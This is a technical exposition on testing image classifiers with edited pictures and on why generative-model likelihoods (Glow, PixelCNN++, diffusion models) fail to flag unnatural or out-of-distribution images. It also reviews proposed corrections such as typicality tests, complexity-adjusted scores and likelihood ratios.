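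The plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but nearly all the generated plates were empty. Vendrow and colleagues therefore used ImageNet's photographs to teach the generator a new "word" for each class. Plates generated with this word looked more like those in ImageNet, and putting them on grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%. Generating empty plates lowered it to 6%. To confirm that the missing food was responsible, they photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass.

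The accidental damage here was a realistic feature that nobody had asked for. A person judging the pictures one at a time would have no reason to object to an empty plate, and a likelihood score might not reveal the problem either. If 5% of ImageNet plates were empty, an empty plate would lower the log-likelihood by log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, which is even less than the drop from moving the cow to the beach.

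The example also shows that the split between the two terms depends on which attributes the tester lists. If the tester lists only the object and background, the image term includes the effect of an empty plate. If the tester adds "food" to the list, they can count how often it appears in training and edited pictures, which would have exposed the problem.

Automatic checks usually cover fewer attributes. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard pictures that did not fit the class name or the requested change, but a picture of an empty plate still fits the word "plate" and could pass. *LANCE* deliberately introduces subjects that rarely or never occur with the correct label, and keeps an edited picture only if it changed in roughly the same way as its caption. That check can catch an edit that altered the wrong thing, if the difference shows up in CLIP's embeddings.

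### A cat with elephant skin

Some combinations never occur naturally. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another. A ResNet-50 network classified the original photograph as "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability and the altered one as "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

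Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, but they recognised that networks trained on photographs might fail on drawings simply because drawings look so different. They describe the conflict pictures as having "a natural statistic".

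For a cat with elephant skin, the probability of the combination is zero, so the rarity term is minus infinity. The image term is undefined because there is no population of such cats in which this picture could be common or rare. No real photograph can serve as a reference either. Researchers disagree about whether a test of this kind can work.

### The case against impossible inputs

Two models can give the same output for every input that could occur and still differ on all other inputs. A model's response to an impossible input therefore may not show how it responds to possible ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour far from its training data as "extrapolation, not interpretation".

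*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model trained on two numbers and their product. If a tester changes the inputs 2, 3 and 6 to 5, 3 and 6, the third number is no longer the product of the first two, which never happened in training. Someone could alter the model's behaviour on such inputs to make a test give any result they wanted, without changing its behaviour on real inputs.

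An experiment can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied experiments that replace part of a network's internal activity. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the 1 from each gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues constructed cases in which an unnatural state activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, and the output still confirms the experimenter's hypothesis. The elephant-skinned cat likewise combines parts of two ordinary pictures, so the answer "elephant" could come from a pathway that plays no part in classifying real photographs.

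### The case for impossible inputs

The opposing view is that only accidental damage spoils the test, and that rarity does no harm even when the edited inputs never occur in the data. The best argument for this view comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1 and always equal in the data, and the model outputs x₁. On real inputs it behaves exactly like a model that outputs x₂, so only the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) can show which input it uses.

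Excluding input combinations that don't occur in the data can lead to a wrong answer about which inputs a model uses. Janzing and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. When they averaged only over combinations that occur in the data, x₂ received half the credit, although the model ignores it. It received none when they let the inputs vary separately. They argue that the question is about what the model calculates from its inputs, and a tester can set those inputs to any values, even ones that couldn't occur together in the world.

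*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right approach depends on whether a tester wants to describe a particular model or the correlations in the data. This difference in purpose explains some apparently conflicting evidence. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that shuffling a dataset's columns can create "impossible data", such as retired children, and reports that restricted shuffling was much better at finding the important variables. But "important" here refers to the process that generated the data, and a model may use other variables.

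Janzing and colleagues show that a tester may need impossible inputs, but their example is unusually simple. Only four functions of x₁ and x₂ fit the real data: x₁, x₂, "both are 1" and "at least one is 1". Two impossible inputs are enough to tell them apart. An image classifier has far too many inputs for a tester to rule out every alternative this way. Testing the network on a picture of a cat with elephant skin shows how it responds to that picture, but the tester must assume that the same features decide its answers on real photographs. That assumption could be wrong even if the picture were flawless, but it has consequences that a tester can check. For example, a network that relies on fur texture should also have trouble with real photographs of hairless cats.

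### Damage in the elephant-skin pictures

Some of the apparent reliance on texture came from the editing method. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Style transfer also covers the background with the new texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when the backgrounds were made white and then gradually restored, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount restored.

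Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict pictures. Their agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose any label, they named the correct shape in 4% of the pictures and the correct texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. With cleaner pictures that each showed only a shape or only a texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 is no preference. The study also used different classes, which may account for part of the change.

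Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided impossible combinations by weakening one feature at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. But shuffling also creates hard edges between the pieces, and this accidental damage could explain part of the drop. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures, so much of the information survived, but this doesn't explain why the network failed to use it.

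Without a natural reference, a tester can still estimate the damage the editing tool causes by using it to give a cat in an image the texture of cat fur. This control edit has no intended rarity, so any loss of accuracy must come from the tool.

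## Likelihood under a generative model and its failure on outliers

The most direct way to score an edited picture is to train a generative model on ordinary pictures and compute the density it assigns to the edited one. However, some pictures unlike the training data score higher than real photographs from the training distribution. Many researchers expected such pictures to score low because training raises the average log-likelihood of the training examples, and since the total probability must remain 1, more density around those examples leaves less for everything else.

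### How generative models compute the score

An autoregressive model treats a picture as a sequence of n values and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model in *PixelCNN++* (2017) predicts every colour value of every pixel, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 predictions. If the model gave each correct value a probability of 1/8, each prediction would contribute 3 bits, and the picture's score would be 3 bits per dimension. The score is exact because every prediction is a complete probability distribution.

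A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns a picture x into an equally long list of numbers z. The designers choose a simple distribution for z, usually a Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the picture:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, is the logarithm of the factor by which f stretches a small region around x. Suppose x is a single number and f(x) = 2x. An interval of width 0.1 in x becomes an interval of width 0.2 in z, so the density at x is twice the density at the matching z, and the volume term is log 2. Glow, a well-known flow for images, chains many steps that scale and shift half of the values by amounts computed from the other half. This makes the volume term easy to calculate, and the log-likelihood is again exact.

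A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates a picture from a hidden code z. To find the density of a picture, one would have to average p(x | z) over all possible codes, which is usually too expensive. A second network, q, instead proposes codes that could have produced the picture, and this gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) over the proposed codes − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the proposed codes differ from the codes the model normally uses. The true log-likelihood may be higher than the bound by an amount that varies from picture to picture, so when an edit changes the bound, the log-likelihood may not have changed by the same amount.

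A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. It can add fresh random noise at each step or follow a fixed path. With a fixed path, every starting point leads to exactly one picture, so the model is a kind of flow. If u is the velocity along the path, the log-density of the moving point changes at this rate:

d log p / dt = −div u

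The divergence, div u, measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart, and this spreading lowers the density. A tester can follow a picture's path back to pure noise, where the density is known, and add up the changes along the way. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, explain that this gives the exact density for the fixed-path version, while the usual method for the random version gives only a lower bound. In practice, the computed value still has small numerical errors, because a computer follows the path in finite steps and usually estimates the divergence from random samples.

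Even when a likelihood is computed exactly, the model's density may be a poor estimate of the training distribution. Guth and colleagues also warn that technical choices, such as how researchers shrink the pictures or convert brightness steps to continuous values, can change a result by 0.5 bits per dimension or more, which is over 1,500 bits for a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels. An original and its edited version are therefore comparable only if the same model scores both after identical processing.

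### Photographs and house numbers

The idea of using a generative model to screen a classifier's inputs dates back to at least 1994. The model would reject any input to which it assigned too low a density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether this would work with modern networks. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They trained another Glow on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

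| Pictures scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training pictures | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test pictures from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| House numbers (left) or digits (right) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| The same value in every position | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

House numbers scored 1.075 bits per dimension better than test photographs from CIFAR-10. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture, or a density roughly 10^994 times as high. The digits scored about 880 bits per picture better than the clothing, in pictures with only 784 values.

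The whole range of scores was shifted, so a few extreme pictures did not cause these averages. House numbers also scored higher than the training data when Glow was trained on photographs of faces or on ImageNet. A PixelCNN and a VAE, which are not flows, produced the same reversal for both pairs of datasets.

The score did detect random noise. A model that gave each of the 256 brightness levels the same probability would use 8 bits per value for any picture, and Glow used nearly twice that for noise. But the plain grey picture, which looks nothing like a photograph of a dog or a truck, had by far the best score in the CIFAR-10 column.

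Pictures of house numbers may occupy so little volume that Glow almost never generates one, as with the grey picture at the centre of the Gaussian. This is little help to a tester who has to decide whether a given picture is natural, because the score measures only density.

To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for outliers, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed that difference. They also trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every picture. House numbers still scored higher than the photographs, so the volume term could not be the only cause.

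Averaging the likelihoods from five Glow models trained from different starting weights left the gap almost unchanged, even though an ensemble often makes fewer confident mistakes than a single network. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house-number images had higher likelihoods throughout training.

The failure disappears when the training and outlier datasets are swapped. Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, and a model trained on digits likewise gave clothing lower likelihoods than digits. These two results alone would suggest that likelihood is a good detector, so testing a score only on outliers that are busier than the training data can give false confidence about how it handles plainer ones.

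### Why a smaller variance raises the likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation based on the variance of the pixel values. Suppose a model of a single number has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its log-density at x is −½ log(2π) − x²/2. For the training data, x² averages 1. For another set with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, it averages 0.25. The second set therefore has a higher average log-density, by 0.375 in natural logarithms, even though the model describes the training data perfectly. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference would be about 1,660 bits.

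The argument for pictures extends this to a more complex density. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of the other pictures, and p the density the model has learned.

1. Near a point x₀, a second-order expansion approximates the log-density: log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½(x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀). Here g is the slope at x₀, and the matrix H describes the curvature.
2. Average this expression over Q, average it over P, and subtract. The constant log p(x₀) cancels.
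3. Assume that P and Q both have the mean x₀. The slope terms then average to zero, which leaves ½ Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)]. Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.
4. Ignore correlations between different values. The result is then half the sum, over all values in the picture, of the curvature times the difference in variance.
5. In a flow with a constant volume term, all the curvature comes from the Gaussian term, which curves downwards. The curvature is therefore negative, and if Q has the smaller variances, so is the difference in variance. Their product is positive, so Q has the higher average log-likelihood.

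For brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the variances of CIFAR-10, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the three colour channels. House numbers have 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. With these figures, the predicted advantage of house numbers is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z and each α depends on the weights of the network. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula favours house numbers whatever weights the network learns. That would explain why averaging five networks did not help and why the gap was present throughout training. It also accounts for the asymmetry, because exchanging P and Q reverses the sign.

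The formula also predicts that greying a picture will raise its score. Greying moves every value towards 128, the middle of the brightness scale, which lowers the contrast. Each value x becomes 128 + a(x − 128), where a is between 0 and 1, so the variance is multiplied by a². With a = 0.8, it falls by 36%. For a single picture, the quadratic term in step 1 penalises the squared distance from x₀, which greying reduces if x₀ is close to plain grey.

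Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed the prediction for both CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Guth and colleagues later found that contrast had the same effect in their own density model, but that changing the brightness made little difference.

However, the derivation is only a rough approximation. An expansion around the average picture is accurate only near that picture, and most photographs are far from it. The average house-number picture also differs from the average CIFAR-10 picture by up to 38 brightness levels at some positions. Step 5 treats the shifts inside the flow as constant, although the network computes them from other parts of the picture.

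A later experiment shows that variance cannot be the whole explanation. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added faint noise to the house numbers and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the pixel variance it reports rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027. This increase fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 of 256 brightness levels. The pixel variance remained well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet the noisy house numbers scored below the CIFAR-10 photographs. Other explanations involve network architecture or the difference between high density and typicality.

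### Cartoons, blurred faces and sketches

Diffusion models generate far better pictures than the models of 2018, but their likelihoods have the same fault. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg searched for the pictures to which diffusion models assign the highest density. They stopped generation while some noise remained, then removed the rest with a non-random method that approximately seeks the most likely result. Starting this method from heavy noise produced blank pictures, moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, and light noise produced blurry pictures.

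The training collections contained no cartoons. For a model of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, ordinary generated samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension, while those from one setting of the high-density method averaged −4.01. Negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1. Each picture has 196,608 values, so the difference is almost a million bits per picture.

They also blurred real photographs of faces from the FFHQ-256 dataset. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all these pictures, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in each picture, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file. Pictures with smaller files had higher likelihoods.

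The 97% figure probably overstates the relationship among ordinary photographs, because it comes from 192 pictures at each of seven blur strengths, including no blur, and blurring changes both file size and likelihood. But the pattern does not depend on blurring. *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), by the same researchers, examined a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed versions of pictures. The correlation between the model's negative log-density and PNG size reached 84%, though this was the highest value across several noise levels and was measured on pictures that still contained noise. Likelihoods also differed between classes, such as foxes and whistles. An edit that replaces one object with another may therefore change the score simply because one of them usually has more detail.

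Lu and colleagues found that several kinds of network rank pictures in much the same order, from plain to busy. The rank correlation between a model's order and a measure based on JPEG file size, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.90 for the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model.

They then retrained some of the networks on a single, very busy picture from CIFAR-10. The retrained Glow ranked the test pictures in nearly the same order as the original had, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. The correlations for iGPT, which predicts pixels much as a language model predicts words, were 0.94 and 0.96. Both networks assigned higher likelihoods to plain pictures even though they had been retrained only on a busy one. PixelCNN++ did not show this effect. Its correlation was only 0.13, and it seemed to assign higher likelihoods to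 pictures that resembled the training image.

Training on one picture is an extreme case, but it shows that a high score need not come from the training data. Part of Glow's preference seems to come from the network's design, because even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained one. The untrained versions of the other two networks had almost no correlation with their trained versions.

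Drawings, like plain photographs, can receive high likelihoods. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) scored several kinds of picture with DenseFlow, a flow model whose likelihoods on ImageNet were among the best at the time. The average negative log-likelihood was 3.4 for real ImageNet photographs, 2.5 for renditions of the same kinds of object, and 1.2 for sketches. DenseFlow therefore assigned sketches a much higher likelihood than the photographs, although sketches are rare in the training data.

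This matters for tests that replace photographs with drawings. A tester who shared Geirhos and colleagues' worry about drawings and checked it with DenseFlow would find that the drawings received higher likelihoods than the original photographs, and might wrongly dismiss the worry.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared a diffusion model's likelihood estimates with two measures of how close a picture is to its neighbours in an embedding. Across 2,000 real photographs, the likelihoods correlated poorly with both measures. A tester therefore can't treat the two kinds of score as interchangeable, though the comparison doesn't show which is right.

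### What common edits do to the score

The table shows how five common edits are expected to change the log-likelihood. "Up" means the edited picture appears more natural than the original.

| Edit | Expected change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Covering an area with plain grey | Up | Tested, but on one picture |
| Blurring | Up | Tested on photographs of faces |
| Adding noise | Down | Tested |
| Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere | Up on a plain background, down on a busy one | Inferred |
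| Filling an area with generated content (inpainting) | Either way, depending on the generator | Inferred from fully generated pictures |

In *D-Flow*, Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) set a square in the middle of an ImageNet photograph to zero. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg describe this square as a grey patch. Under a flow model trained on ImageNet, the score improved from 2.02 to 1.84 bits per dimension, a gain of about 8,800 bits over the whole 128 by 128 pixel picture. One picture is weak evidence about grey masks on its own, but the result agrees with the very good scores of constant pictures.

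The sharp border of a mask should lower the picture's likelihood, but a rough calculation shows why this may not matter much. Suppose a tester covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. At 3.464 bits per value, the original content of the square takes about 2,660 bits to encode. After the edit, the 196 pixels inside the border might take 0.589 bits per value, as in a constant picture, or about 350 bits in total. Even if each value in the 60 border pixels took 8 bits, the border would add only 1,440 bits. The masked square would still take about 870 fewer bits than the original.

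Many small masks have more border than one large mask of the same total area, so their effect on the score is harder to predict. For example, when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, the remaining pixels were isolated among grey ones. The score might fall sharply on such an image even though most of it is plain.

However, a filter that discards edited pictures with low likelihoods would probably accept a picture with a single large mask, such as one in which a tester has covered the pasture behind a cow with grey, although no ordinary photograph looks like that. The filter would also favour edits that blur the background, since blurring removes the fine detail that takes the most bits to encode. This prediction about blurred backgrounds is an inference, because the blurring experiment used whole photographs of faces, but there is little reason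 to expect the opposite.

Adding noise has the opposite effect. *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021) reports that the log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images under PixelCNN++ fell as the standard deviation of added Gaussian noise rose from 0 to 50. Together with the experiment by Lu and colleagues, this makes noise the best-tested edit in the table.

Information theory explains why even faint noise lowers the likelihood so much. Independent random noise is unpredictable, so a model needs bits to encode it at every value. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s brightness levels, the average is at least about log₂(4.13 s) bits per value. In the experiment on house numbers, s was 1.6, which gives a minimum of 2.7 bits. House numbers averaged only 2.389 bits before the noise was added, so no model could have maintained that score. A person would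 hardly notice such noise, and it may not affect a classifier, but it can change the likelihood far more than moving a cow from a pasture to a beach.

A poor score after an edit is therefore informative if the tester suspects that the editing tool added noise or fine texture. A good score does not rule out damage, because a blurred or blank area in the same picture may offset the noise.

In cut-and-paste edits, the new background probably affects the likelihood more than how cleanly the object was cut out. Plain images get higher likelihoods than textured ones, so moving an object onto smooth sand should raise the likelihood, and moving it into dense foliage should lower it.

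A seam could have a much smaller effect than the new background. As an invented example, take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels in which the outline of the cow is 600 pixels long and a hard edge adds 5 bits to each of the three colour values at each outline pixel. The seam then adds 9,000 bits. If the background fills three quarters of the picture and sand needs 0.3 fewer bits per value than grass, the new background removes about 34,000 bits, almost four times as many as the seam adds.

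Softening the edge would make the seam even harder to detect. Editors often soften it by blending the object with the background, and Guth and colleagues found that linearly blending two pictures usually raises the density. A cow with a semi-transparent outline might therefore get a higher density than one with a clean edge, although real cows have no such outline.

The effect of inpainting is the hardest to predict. Sehwag and colleagues generated images with BigGAN and a standard diffusion model, which had negative log-likelihoods of 3.1 and 3.3 under DenseFlow. Both values are slightly lower than the 3.4 for real photographs, so content from these generators might slightly raise an edited image's likelihood.

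*Autoregressive Models* (2019) reports a very different result for another generator, WGAN-GP, trained on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the generated images as visually indistinguishable from real ones, yet they averaged 6.52 bits per dimension under PixelCNN++, compared with 2.92 for CIFAR-10 test images, a gap of about 11,000 bits per image. The score also stayed roughly constant during the generator's training while image quality improved, so it was not measuring realism as people would judge it. The generator may have left faint pixel patterns that people overlook but to which PixelCNN++ assigns low probability.

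Neither study tested images that mix generated and original pixels, as inpainted pictures do. Some inpainting tools also rebuild the whole picture from a compressed version, which can remove fine detail outside the edited area. This loss of detail could raise the score even if the new content was poor.

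## Explanations of the failure and the corrections they suggest

The variance argument explains only part of the failure. Other researchers have suggested that the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the simplicity of the outliers, the influence of backgrounds, or errors in the models, and most also propose a corrected score. Their experiments nearly always use outliers from a different dataset, such as images of house numbers for a model trained on images of animals and vehicles, so the results apply only partly to edited photographs.

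### The typicality test

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that images of house numbers may resemble the grey picture at the centre of the Gaussian, which has a high density but lies outside the typical set. If this explains the failure, a tester should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

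Their test applies to a batch of M inputs:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training examples, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Average it over the batch. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Draw many random batches of M from real examples held back from training, and compute the same statistic for each.
4. Flag the batch if its statistic is larger than 99% of those from step 3.

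The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged. It flagged between 1% and 5% of batches of ordinary test pictures.

| Model and training set | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

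Larger batches do not help detect the letters, because the letters and the clothing have almost the same distribution of likelihoods. A Glow model trained on faces had a similar problem with CIFAR-10. The average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 pictures was closer to the training average than that of new photographs of faces, so any threshold on this distance that rejected the CIFAR-10 pictures would also have rejected the new faces.

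Testers often have many pictures edited in the same way, which suits a batch test. But the test can flag real photographs of an unusual scene. If the training pictures average 3.60 bits per dimension, like the cows in pasture in the earlier invented example, the test would flag 50 real photographs of cows on beaches because their average of 3.30 is more than four standard errors below that. With a single picture, the test would miss most edits, because their scores would stay within the wide range for real photographs.

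### Simple pictures take few bits

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attributed the failure to the simplicity of the outliers. They simplified images of random noise by averaging blocks of pixels, from 2 by 2 blocks up to a single block that filled the image with one colour. The log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew.

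They then measured complexity by an image's file size after lossless compression, which shrinks a file without discarding data. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size across their datasets was below −0.9. A tester could therefore have detected outliers about as accurately with compressed size as with the model's likelihood.

Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits, from the negative log-likelihood:

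S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher score S means a more unusual picture. A model trained on photographs of animals should encode a new one in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor does, which makes S negative. Its advantage should be smaller on a picture of a house number, even though both methods need few bits for it. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Pictures compared with the training set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
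|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well on plain outliers. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs of other objects, and it makes PixelCNN++ worse on TinyImageNet. The last row should be 0.5, because those pictures are in-distribution. Glow's 0.618 suggests some overfitting to the training pictures, which may inflate its other results too. An edited photograph usually resembles the CIFAR-100 pictures more than it resembles a house number, so the modest gains are the relevant ones for most edits.

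### Background statistics and likelihood ratios

A picture's log-likelihood adds up contributions from every pixel, so pixels that have little to do with the subject can dominate the total. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that this explains the failure of PixelCNN. They trained a second, "background" model on training inputs with random changes, which damage the subject but preserve more general statistics. Their score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

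log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p is the ordinary model and p₀ the background model. Suppose a picture consists of an independent background b and subject s, so that log p(x) = log p(b) + log p(s), and likewise for p₀. If both models give the background the same probability, the background terms cancel and only log p(s) − log p₀(s) remains. This likelihood ratio improved detection considerably on pictures and genetic sequences. Serrà and colleagues object that the method requires both models to capture the background equally well and adds two settings to choose.

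"Background" here means whatever statistics remain after the random changes. These may include part of the subject, and would include much of the scenery behind a cow. If an editing tool produces sand that is slightly too smooth, both models may assign it equal probability, and the ratio would then cancel out the damage that the tester wanted to detect.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why both the ratio and the complexity correction help. If the pictures come from a distribution Q, their average negative log-likelihood is a sum:

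average of −log p(x) = KL(Q ‖ p) + H(Q)

The KL term measures how badly the model fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on house numbers. Nobody knows how each average divides between the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Suppose, for example, CIFAR-10 has an entropy of 3.20 and a KL term of 0.26, while house numbers have an entropy of 1.50 and a KL term of 0.89. The model would then fit house numbers much worse but still give them a better (lower) score, because their entropy is so much lower.

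A ratio removes the entropy, since H(Q) appears in the average for both models, and leaves only the difference between the two KL terms. The result therefore depends on the background model, and the ratio will not reveal outliers that fit both models equally badly.

The same equation shows how outliers can pass the typicality test, which compares the sum of the two terms with the entropy of the training distribution. Pictures with an entropy of 1.50 and a KL term of 1.96 would average 3.46, the same as the CIFAR-10 test pictures, even though the model fits them very poorly.

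### Low local dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that models almost never generate such outliers because the outliers occupy regions that are thin in many directions and so have very little volume. A region's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it is not thin.

For example, Glow assigned house numbers a density about 10^994 times that of CIFAR-10 photographs. If the region around the house numbers were ten times thinner than the region around the photographs in each of 1,000 directions, its volume would be 10^1,000 times smaller. Glow would then generate pictures from it about a million times less often, despite the higher density.

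The correction counts a picture as in-distribution only if its likelihood and its local dimension each exceed a threshold. This detected outliers much better than likelihood alone. The dimension estimates are less certain, because the researchers' method for diffusion models gives very different values from older methods. The researchers suggest that detection works anyway because it depends only on how the estimates rank the pictures.

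A large grey mask would probably fail the dimension threshold, because there are few ways to vary a flat square that keep the image plausible under the model. But a real photograph of a cow against an empty sky might also fail, because its local dimension is low too.

### Is the model at fault?

None of these explanations requires the model's density to be wrong. Other researchers think it is wrong, and that a better model would not have the problem. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise two versions of this view. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue that the design of normalizing flows leads them to learn generic features that all images share, and that these outweigh what they learn about the particular dataset. Changing the design improved detection.

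Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that the models are inaccurate. Suppose the distribution behind CIFAR-10 can never produce an image of a house number. A perfect model would then give every such image a likelihood of zero. Real models give these images high likelihoods, so they cannot be perfect.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption that the two kinds of picture never overlap, because adding even very faint Gaussian noise to a dataset makes the density positive everywhere. This objection is weak. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a picture of a house number differs from every noise-free picture in the distribution by 50 levels at each value. A perfect model would assign the house number about 1,800 bits per value, compared with the 2.4 that Glow assigns, so it would still detect the house number easily.

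A better reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' argument is that large image collections contain mistakes, and perhaps one picture in a million in the distribution behind CIFAR-10 is in effect a house number. Even that share could be enough to give house numbers a higher density than the photographs. A factor of a million lowers the log-density of each picture by only 20 bits, while house numbers scored about 3,300 bits better than the photographs. The argument therefore holds only if house numbers are practically impossible under that distribution, not just very rare.

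The same applies to editing damage. If one training photograph in a million were a crude cut-and-paste job, a perfect model would use only about 20 bits to encode that an edited picture belongs to that group. It would use more bits to encode the shape of the outline, but smoother scenery could easily offset them.

### The argument from coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh make a more general case against density. Their argument has six steps:

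1. Whether something is an outlier depends on the thing itself, such as the cow in the photograph, and not on the numbers used to record it.
2. An invertible change of coordinates preserves all the information in those numbers.
3. With unlimited data and a perfect density, a correct method must therefore give the same answer in any such coordinates.
4. Changing the coordinates changes the density, because stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density.
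5. For practically any ranking of the inputs, there is an invertible change of coordinates that makes the density follow it.
6. A method that relies on density alone therefore cannot be correct in general, even with a perfect model.

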